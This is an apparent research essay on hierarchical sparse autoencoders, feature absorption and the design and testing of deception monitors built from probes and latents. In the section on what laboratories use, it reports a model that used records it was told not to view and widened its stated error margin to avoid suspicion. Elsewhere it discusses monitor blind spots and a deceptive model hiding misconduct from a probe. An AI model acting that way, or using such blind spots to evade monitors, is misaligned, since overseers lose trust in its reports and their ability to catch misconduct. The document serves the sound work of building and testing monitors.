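Telling a user that a weak novel is ready for publishers is both a lie and flattery. Neither category contains the other, since flattery can be sincere and many lies are unpleasant. In a tree, a concept can have only one parent, so this one could go under lies or flattery but not both. The Gene Ontology avoids this limit by using a graph in which a term can have several parents, as *Programmed cell death in host-symbiont associations, viewed through the Gene Ontology* describes.

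Guarino and Welty's work gives a reason not to add parents freely. After they cleaned up their example hierarchy, far fewer classes had several parents, because many of the extra links had never meant "is a". They would probably treat flattery as they treat the colour red, as an attribute of things that already have a place in the hierarchy. A flattering lie would then need only one parent, with flattery recorded as an attribute.

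That solution doesn't work for an SAE, which has no separate place for attributes. The SAE would need a latent for flattery, and both that latent and the "deception" latent would have to fire on the flattering lie for the monitors that rely on them to catch it.

The incentive for absorption is also greater when a concept has two parents, as flattering lies do in deception and flattery. If deception, flattery and whatever else is particular to flattering lies have orthogonal directions, each present with strength 1, three separate latents give an L1 norm of 3, while one merged latent gives $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The reduction is 1.27, compared with 0.59 for a child with one parent, and with the merged latent the monitors for deception and flattery both miss the case.

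Now suppose a gated tree puts the child under "flattery". The gate makes "flattery" fire whenever the child does, but the child can still absorb "deception", for a total penalty of $1 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.41. Unless another part of the training loss discourages this, the "deception" monitor can miss cases that the "flattery" monitor catches. The synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can't be used to measure how often this happens, because no feature in its hierarchy has two parents.

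Trees often have a further rule that siblings must exclude each other. Burgun and Bodenreider consider this too strict for medicine. It is also too strict for deception, since one reply can both invent a figure and leave out an audit.

### Seven requirements for a learned hierarchy

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, by Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, brings standards of this kind to SAEs. It draws on Brachman and on research into taxonomies, and it allows a concept to have several parents. It sets seven requirements:

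| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each latent stands for a concept that people can understand |
| Hierarchical abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | The children of a parent resemble one another |
| Activation implication | Whenever a child fires, its parent fires |
| Activation dominance | The parent usually fires at least as strongly as the child |
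| Frequent refinement | When a parent fires, at least one of its children usually does too |
| Conditional correlation | A parent fires more strongly when its children do |

Activation implication is the Gene Ontology's ancestor rule applied to latents. The other requirements on firing go beyond it, because they concern strength and because they also run from parent to child. Write $a_p$ for the strength of the parent latent and $a_c$ for that of a child. Three of the scores are

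$$\text{implication} = P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0),$$

$$\text{dominance} = P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0),$$

$$\text{correlation} = \rho\bigl(a_p,\ \max_c a_c\bigr).$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists of numbers are ordered. It is computed over every input on which at least one child fires, even if the parent does not.

In an invented example, a parent has one child, which fires on four inputs with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4:

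| Parent's strength on the four inputs | Implication | Dominance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 4, 3, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.95 |
| 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first row shows a healthy pair. The second shows soft absorption. The parent always fires, so the ancestor rule holds, but it fires more weakly as the child fires more strongly. A monitor that flags inputs on which the parent's activation is above 2.5 would catch the first two and miss the two on which the child is strongest. A deception monitor could therefore miss the most blatant fabrications. In the third row, the parent doesn't fire on the last two inputs, but dominance is calculated without those inputs, so the failure doesn't affect the score.

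The last row is ambiguous because the child may have taken over half of the parent's direction, or the parent's concept may just be weaker. For example, the first letter seems to be a small part of how Gemma represents "short", so a perfect "starts with S" latent would probably fail the dominance test on that word. Low dominance is therefore weak evidence of soft absorption unless the correlation is also low. Comparing strengths also assumes that the two latents use the same scale, which depends on the lengths of their decoder directions.

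The remaining scores do not depend on how strongly parent and child fire together. Grandien and colleagues measure a latent's specificity by how similar the inputs that activate it are to one another. Hierarchical abstractness is the share of links in which the child is more specific than the parent. The human-made hierarchy of the image collection ImageNet scored 0.94, so this score seems to measure what it should. The ImageNet test covered specificity and sibling similarity, but not the scores based on firing.

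### Six kinds of SAE, tested on images

Grandien and colleagues trained all their SAEs on representations of images from three models. CLIP, which links images with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone, each turn a whole image into a single vector. The third model, Gemma 4 E2B, is a language model that also accepts images. The researchers gave it images without text and read its activations for 280 patches of each image. Each SAE had about 6,100 latents.

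Apart from the H-SAE, none of the designs comes with a complete list of parents and children, so the researchers built one for each. They drew a link wherever the parent fired on at least 90 percent of the child's activity. They then removed small isolated groups, latents with hundreds of children, and links that a longer path already implied. The results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs, were:

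| Type of SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE (separate sparsity weights for groups of latents) | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested by dictionary size | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested by sparsity level | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies have only two levels. The plain Top-K SAE did better than one might expect, since about a third of its latents formed a hierarchy in which siblings were similar and children were mostly more specific than their parents. But its parents and children were inconsistent in strength, and children often did not fire when their parent did.

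Soft absorption appeared in every design that produced a hierarchy. The average correlation between parent and child strength was above zero in each, but many parents' strength still fell as their children's rose. The Matryoshka designs reduced hard absorption but did not remove soft absorption.

Nesting by sparsity level gave the deepest hierarchy and the most consistent firing. This is surprising, because the earlier two-feature calculation suggested that such nesting rewards merged latents. The settings may explain the difference, since the sparsest reconstruction here used 64 latents rather than one or two, and the densest could use all 6,144, which leaves little reason to merge them. Some of the depth may also be repetition, because for about 1,700 latents in this SAE, the nearest sibling fired on largely the same images, and specificity hardly increased below the second level.

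Nesting by dictionary size produced mainly abstract latents, with specificity close to random. This result is less encouraging for monitors, because nesting by dictionary size is the version that did well in the absorption tests on language models.

The H-SAE's parents and children fired together consistently, as its design requires, but the children's meanings were close to random. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while its children had no clear connection to either. In nearly every link, the child was less specific than the parent. Muchane and colleagues found readable children in their H-SAE for text, such as "divorce" under "marriage", so the failure may depend on the data or the settings. Still, the failure shows that latents can follow the ancestor rule perfectly without forming a meaningful hierarchy.

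Matching pursuit reconstructed the CLIP vectors best, leaving 6 percent of the variance unexplained compared with 11 percent for Top-K, but no pair of its latents passed the test for a link. On Gemma 4, two of the three runs produced a single parent with its children. The researchers think that subtracting each chosen latent's contribution keeps similar latents from firing together. A merged latent would have the same effect.

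### Birds, angels and eggs

Individual examples show how far these hierarchies depart from the ontologists' "is a" relation. In the SAE nested by sparsity level, a latent for birds had various kinds of bird below it, but also angels, presumably because of their wings. Chickens divided into roosters, hens and eggs, though an egg is not a kind of chicken. A latent for "pool" covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, apparently because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for all three. Guarino and Welty found a similar confusion in "country", which can mean a region or a state. Prussia, for example, still exists as a region but not as a state. They solved the problem by splitting the class in two.

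Grandien and colleagues would accept some of these links because their definition of a hierarchy is deliberately wider. It lets "tennis racket" fall under "tennis" as a specific aspect of it. That can work for a monitor that classifies images rather than objects, since a picture with a tennis racket is usually about tennis. But the link has exceptions, as in the Addison's disease example. A monitor for chickens that relied on the egg latent would raise a false alarm on a picture of a carton of eggs with no chicken in it.

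### The trouble with building the graph from co-firing

The most serious limit is that the researchers' method for finding links excludes pairs in which the parent often fails to fire. Suppose a "fabrication" latent fires on 100 replies, always with the same strength, and the "deception" latent fires on 60 of them. That pair falls short of 90 percent and gets no link, so its 40 missed cases never enter the scores. The worse the hard absorption, the more certain the pair is to be excluded. A high implication score is therefore largely a result of the selection, as Grandien and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't show how often parents fail to fire across the whole dictionary.

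They repeated the test on CLIP with links based on how similarly two latents fire. The ranking of the designs stayed much the same, but the scores for implication, dominance and correlation were lower, as expected if selecting pairs that fire together makes a hierarchy look better than it is. This method also let them build a hierarchy for matching pursuit, but its parents fired on only 12 percent of the inputs that activated their children, and only 3 percent of the children were more specific than their parents.

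A link that needs only 90 percent agreement means "is generally a", so it may not hold across a chain of such links. The 70 percent rule for lattices has the same problem. Raising the threshold wouldn't make the links meaningful. *Tree SAE* found a pair in a Matryoshka SAE in which the supposed parent fired on 98 percent of the child's inputs but represented an unrelated concept.

The comparison with the H-SAE is also uneven. The H-SAE's hierarchy includes every latent, while the others include only latents that passed the test and survived the pruning. Pruning raised the specificity of the Top-K hierarchy, so this difference may explain part of the H-SAE's poor result, but it probably doesn't explain why the H-SAE's children are consistently less specific than their parents.

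Decoder directions can also reveal links, and Zhang and colleagues used them in *HiPACE* after their measure based on firing failed. The definition of the parent direction varied with depth. In the middle layers it was the average of a family's members, and in the deepest layer they tested it was the main axis along which the members differed. A search that used only one of these definitions could miss parents in other layers.

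People would have to supply at least some of the links for deception. If another latent fires on most fabrications in place of the "deception" latent, a graph built from co-firing will omit the link between them, which is the one a designer needs to check. A hand-made list such as the one above includes that link from the start, and the designer can then use labelled replies to test whether the parent fires on each kind of case. Grandien and colleagues suggest a related compromise for training, in which people fix the upper part of the hierarchy and the SAE learns the rest.

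## How can a monitor for a broad category be built and tested?

A designer who has a list of the types of deception can build the monitor in at least six ways. These methods differ in how many labelled replies they need and which cases they are likely to miss.

| Monitor | Labels needed | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | Examples of the broad category | Types absent from the training data |
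| Probe over many latents | Examples of the broad category | Types whose latents did not fire in the training data, and anything the SAE fails to rebuild |
| One latent from a hierarchical SAE | Enough to choose and test the latent | Any absorption the design fails to prevent |
| Parent latent or any known child | Enough to find and check the children | Types whose latents nobody has listed |
| Parent latent's score before Top-K selection | Enough to set a threshold | Cases to which the encoder gives a low score |
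| One dense probe per subtype | Examples of every subtype | Types nobody has listed, and cases lost to stricter thresholds |

### Dense probes usually win where labels exist

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods that read the activation directly. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained probes on Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE probe, they fitted a logistic regression to only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

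One study tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods improves results. For each of 113 tasks, the study selected the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. It selected an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes. SAE probes brought no meaningful gain with very few training examples, very unequal classes or many wrong labels.

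Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to monitoring, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some requests included a jailbreak, text meant to get around a model's safety training, and the final test used jailbreaks absent from the training data. A dense probe had an AUROC of 0.999. Single latents did much worse and could not even fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data but did worse on the new jailbreaks, although the researchers had expected sparse probes to generalise better. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority, partly because of these results.

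One of their checks helps separate absorption from other losses. They trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction, and its AUROC on the final test was 0.048 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activation. Absorption can't explain this drop, because it leaves the broad direction in the reconstruction. The SAE had probably lost some of the information altogether. Absorption could explain part of the remaining gap between single latents and dense probes. The researchers also consider it possible that harmful intent combines many simpler concepts, which could explain part of the gap too.

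A latent from the 113-task study shows how an SAE probe can fail on new kinds of text. Labeled "mentions of living rooms", it detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. If another latent fires on the French phrase and writes the same direction, this is absorption, but they did not look for one. The label gives no sign that the latent works only in some languages.

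### The case for probes on latents

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, reached a more favourable conclusion about OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took each latent's highest activation in a passage (max-pooling) and trained a probe on the 1,000 most informative latents. These probes detected harassment, violence and incorrect answers better than dense probes on the last token, but did worse on sentiment when training data was scarce.

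Much of this advantage may come from reading every token. When Kantamneni and colleagues max-pooled their SAE probes but left the dense probes on the last token, the SAE probes won on 19.6 percent of tasks, up from 2.2 percent. That share fell to 8.7 percent once the dense methods included a probe that also reads every token and learns which ones matter.

The max-pooled probes also generalised less reliably. In two of four tests on an unfamiliar kind of text, they did worse than dense probes that had matched them on familiar text. They did particularly poorly when Tillman and Mossing trained them on English passages and tested them on other languages, which fits the behaviour of the living-room latent.

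Where extra computation is acceptable, Tillman and Mossing recommend adding a question to the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and training a dense probe on the last token of the combined text. This method needed the fewest labels, but they warn that a deceptive model might recognise the question and hide its misconduct.

### Finding categories that nobody has labelled

The main drawback of dense probes is that they need labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, point out that every new model and every new area of harm requires retraining with new labels. They trained probes on 20 models, using between 32 and a million labels, and derived formulas for the error. Formulas fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72 percent of cases. Such formulas help a designer decide how many labels to collect,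 but only for a category that somebody has already thought of.

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody has specified. In one of their examples, researchers trained an SAE on news headlines, selected latents that predicted how many people engaged with a headline, and turned their labels into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model. A second study with the same lead author used latents to examine which replies people prefer, and found that people often preferred toxic ones.

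Absorption is less of a problem when researchers use latents to discover concepts, because once they have found a concept, they can label texts for it directly and no longer need the latent. A "deception" latent that misses deception by omission could still lead them to the concept of deception, but a monitor that relied on the latent would keep missing those cases.

Latents can also reveal faults in training data. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind noticed that one of their best latents seemed to respond to question marks, and found that only their harmless examples contained questions. A dense probe could have learned this difference instead of harmful intent. Dense probes can reveal such faults too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a dense probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

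An SAE can suggest only the concepts it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered 9 percent of the true features in a synthetic test. So if no latent seems to represent a particular type of deception, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Repairing a monitor that reads one latent

A monitor based on one latent can still make sense when labels are scarce or people need to understand why it flagged an input. The simplest improvement is to read a few more latents. In Chanin's audit, average accuracy on the same 113 tasks rose from 76.3 percent with one Gemma Scope latent to 80.0 percent with five.

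The benefit of a hierarchical SAE is less certain. Bussmann's team found that single latents from Matryoshka SAEs did better on 35 classification tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, including a Matryoshka SAE, on their larger set of tasks and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in newer designs. Their main comparison used 16 latents at a time, which may have hidden some of the benefit because other latents could make up for gaps in a parent.

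Another repair is to flag a reply whenever the parent latent or any known child latent fires, which enforces the ancestor rule from ontology design. As with the spelling latents, this adds false alarms when a child latent also fires outside the category. In the earlier invented example, a "deception" latent fired on 30 of 90 deceptive replies and 2 of 910 honest ones. Suppose an "omission" latent fires on 24 of the 30 omissions, all of which the first latent missed. Suppose it also fires on 36 honest replies that leave out something harmless and that the first latent did not flag. Using both latents raises recall from 33 to 60 percent but lowers precision from 94 to 59 percent.

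A probe trained on the parent and its children could handle this better by giving each latent its own weight, but it would need labelled examples of each type. The list of children could also be long, since there were dozens of absorbing latents for a single letter in the spelling experiments. No one seems to have published a test of the rule on deception latents.

In a Top-K SAE, the monitor can instead use the parent's score from before the selection step. This score was often positive on tokens where the parent did not fire. Tillman and Mossing found that probes on these pre-selection scores did about as well as probes on the latents' final activity. But those probes used many latents at once, so the result doesn't show how much recall a monitor would regain by using a single parent's score.

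### One probe per subtype

Dense probes for separate types of deception each need their own examples, and some types may be rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on 1 to 10 examples of the target category, with either the same number of negative examples or many more. On a test of honesty in Llama 3.3 70B, using 340 negative examples raised the average AUROC of the best probes by 0.055 and recall at a 1 percent false alarm rate by 3.4 percentage points. On spam detection, with 1,750 negative examples, the gains were 0.045 and 9.3 points.

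They also had a language model write extra spam. Adding a modest amount helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but adding ten or twenty times as much made the probes worse, probably because they learned the language model's style. The researchers caution that spam is a simple concept for modern models, so the results may not carry over to subtle misconduct.

A deception probe's performance depends heavily on the prompts used to produce its training examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the choice of honest and dishonest prompts explained about 71 percent of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while the layer and the set of training facts each explained less than 3 percent. A designer with limited time should therefore work on the prompts first.

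### What combining detectors costs

The obvious way to combine several probes is to flag a reply if any of them does. Suppose there are $n$ probes, each of which wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of honest replies, and their errors are independent. The combined false alarm rate is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^n .$$

For sixteen probes with a rate of 1 percent each, this is $1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.149$, or about 15 percent. To hold the total at 1 percent, each probe may wrongly flag only

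$$1 - 0.99^{1/16} \approx 0.0006,$$

or about 0.06 percent of honest replies. If the errors overlap completely, sixteen probes at 1 percent still give 1 percent together. If they never overlap, the total is 16 percent.

Stricter thresholds reduce recall. As an illustration, suppose a probe's scores for honest replies and for lies of its type follow two bell curves of the same width, and the probe catches 80 percent of those lies at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. With a combined rate of 1 percent and independent errors, the results are:

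| Number of probes | False alarm rate per probe | Recall of the matching probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 64% |
| 16 | 0.06% | 48% |

The other probes may catch some of the lies that the matching probe misses, so the combined recall could be higher. But each additional probe has to improve detection enough to make up for the stricter thresholds. It therefore makes sense to use one probe for each group of types that the model represents similarly. For deception, that may mean about four probes instead of sixteen.

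Moustafa and colleagues suggest a gate that sends each reply to the specialised probe for its context. If only one probe judges each reply, false alarms from the different probes don't accumulate, but a reply that should be flagged may be missed if the gate sends it to the wrong probe.

Even a false alarm rate of 1 percent can be too high when misconduct is rare. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that some kinds of misbehaviour, such as working around safety classifiers, occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. At that rate, a million completions contain at most 100 cases. A monitor with 80 percent recall and a 1 percent false alarm rate would catch at most 80 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. With a 15 percent false alarm rate, it would raise about 150,000.

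A second check can make these numbers manageable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with two thresholds that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe alone classifies requests that score very low or very high, and a language model reads the rest. In one configuration, the language model read 8 percent of requests, and the combination had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. If sixteen probes each flagged 1 percent of requests and a language model read every flagged request, it would have about twice as much to read.

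The second check is most useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defences for Anthropic's models, found that on jailbreak attempts, the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than the errors of two separate classifiers.

### What laboratories use

Dense probes are already in use. Google DeepMind has deployed misuse probes in Gemini, drawing on findings by Kramár and colleagues. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 combined with a small classifier could resist jailbreaks better than the small classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes a different approach at OpenAI: moderation models, safety classifiers and monitors that read a model's reasoning.

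Anthropic's system cards describe SAE latents mainly as tools for investigation. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it experimented with using them to study the model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, it used latents for deception, distress and other concepts to search training transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of that card, says the search flagged transcripts in which a latent reached the 99th percentile of its activity. A threshold this high suits a search for striking cases, but soft absorption could keep a "deception" latent below it when a narrower latent fires strongly.

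In one episode from the Mythos Preview card, researchers read several latents together. The model had instructions not to look at certain database records, but one of its searches was too broad and returned the answer to its task. It submitted the answer and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Latents for cheating, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion fired during the episode. A second tool, which describes activations in words, produced a similar description. Using several latents and a second tool can help when any one latent misses a case.

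However, Anthropic also treated a lack of activity as evidence. In the card, it took the absence of any worrying active latent when the model wrote the search as a sign that the search was an accident. The search may well have been an accident, but absorption weakens the inference, because a narrower latent with a harmless-looking label could have fired instead. Anthropic was more cautious about a probe for whether the model recognises that it is being tested, calling the probe "somewhat noisy" and giving more weight to cases that the second tool also flagged.

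### A test procedure

Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini is a good model for testing a monitor. They report separate error rates for nine kinds of data, including short attacks, long attacks and harmless requests that resemble attacks. They kept long attacks, existing jailbreaks and attacks from an automated adversary out of both training and the choice of thresholds. A similar procedure for deception, which starts like the earlier test for absorption, would be:

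1. List the subtypes and settle borderline cases, such as harmless omissions and role-play. Collect deceptive replies of each type, along with honest replies that resemble them in topic and format.
2. Check that the model knows the truth. Tyagi and Heimersheim used only questions that the model answered correctly under neutral prompts.
3. Train the monitor on all subtypes but one, and test it on the one left out. Repeat this for every subtype, then train a version on all of them.
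4. Set the threshold on honest replies that are not in the test set. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, 1,000 honest replies give about ten false alarms. At 0.06 percent, it takes about 16,000 replies to get ten.
5. Report recall for each subtype at that threshold, with the number of cases. With 50 cases and a recall of 80 percent, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.
6. Record which latents fire on the missed replies, and compare them with the latents that fire on detected lies and on honest replies.
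7. Repair the monitor and test it again on new replies.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Subtype | Recall when included in training | Recall when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 92% | 75% |
| Omission | 84% | 20% |
| Exaggeration | 88% | 79% |

If the subtypes are equally common, average recall with full training is 88 percent. That average doesn't show that the monitor has trouble detecting omissions when it is trained without examples of them. Results for subtypes left out of training better indicate how the monitor will handle subtypes that nobody has listed.

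Suppose that in step 6 a latent labelled "financial audits" fires on 30 of 40 missed omissions but on few honest replies. If the monitor reads a "deception" latent, the audit latent may have absorbed the deception direction, which the ablation test described earlier can check. If the monitor is a dense probe, the latent still shows that the misses share a topic, so it is sensible to add omissions about audits to the training data, along with honest replies on the same subject. The final test has to use new replies, because the designer chose the repair to fit the old misses.
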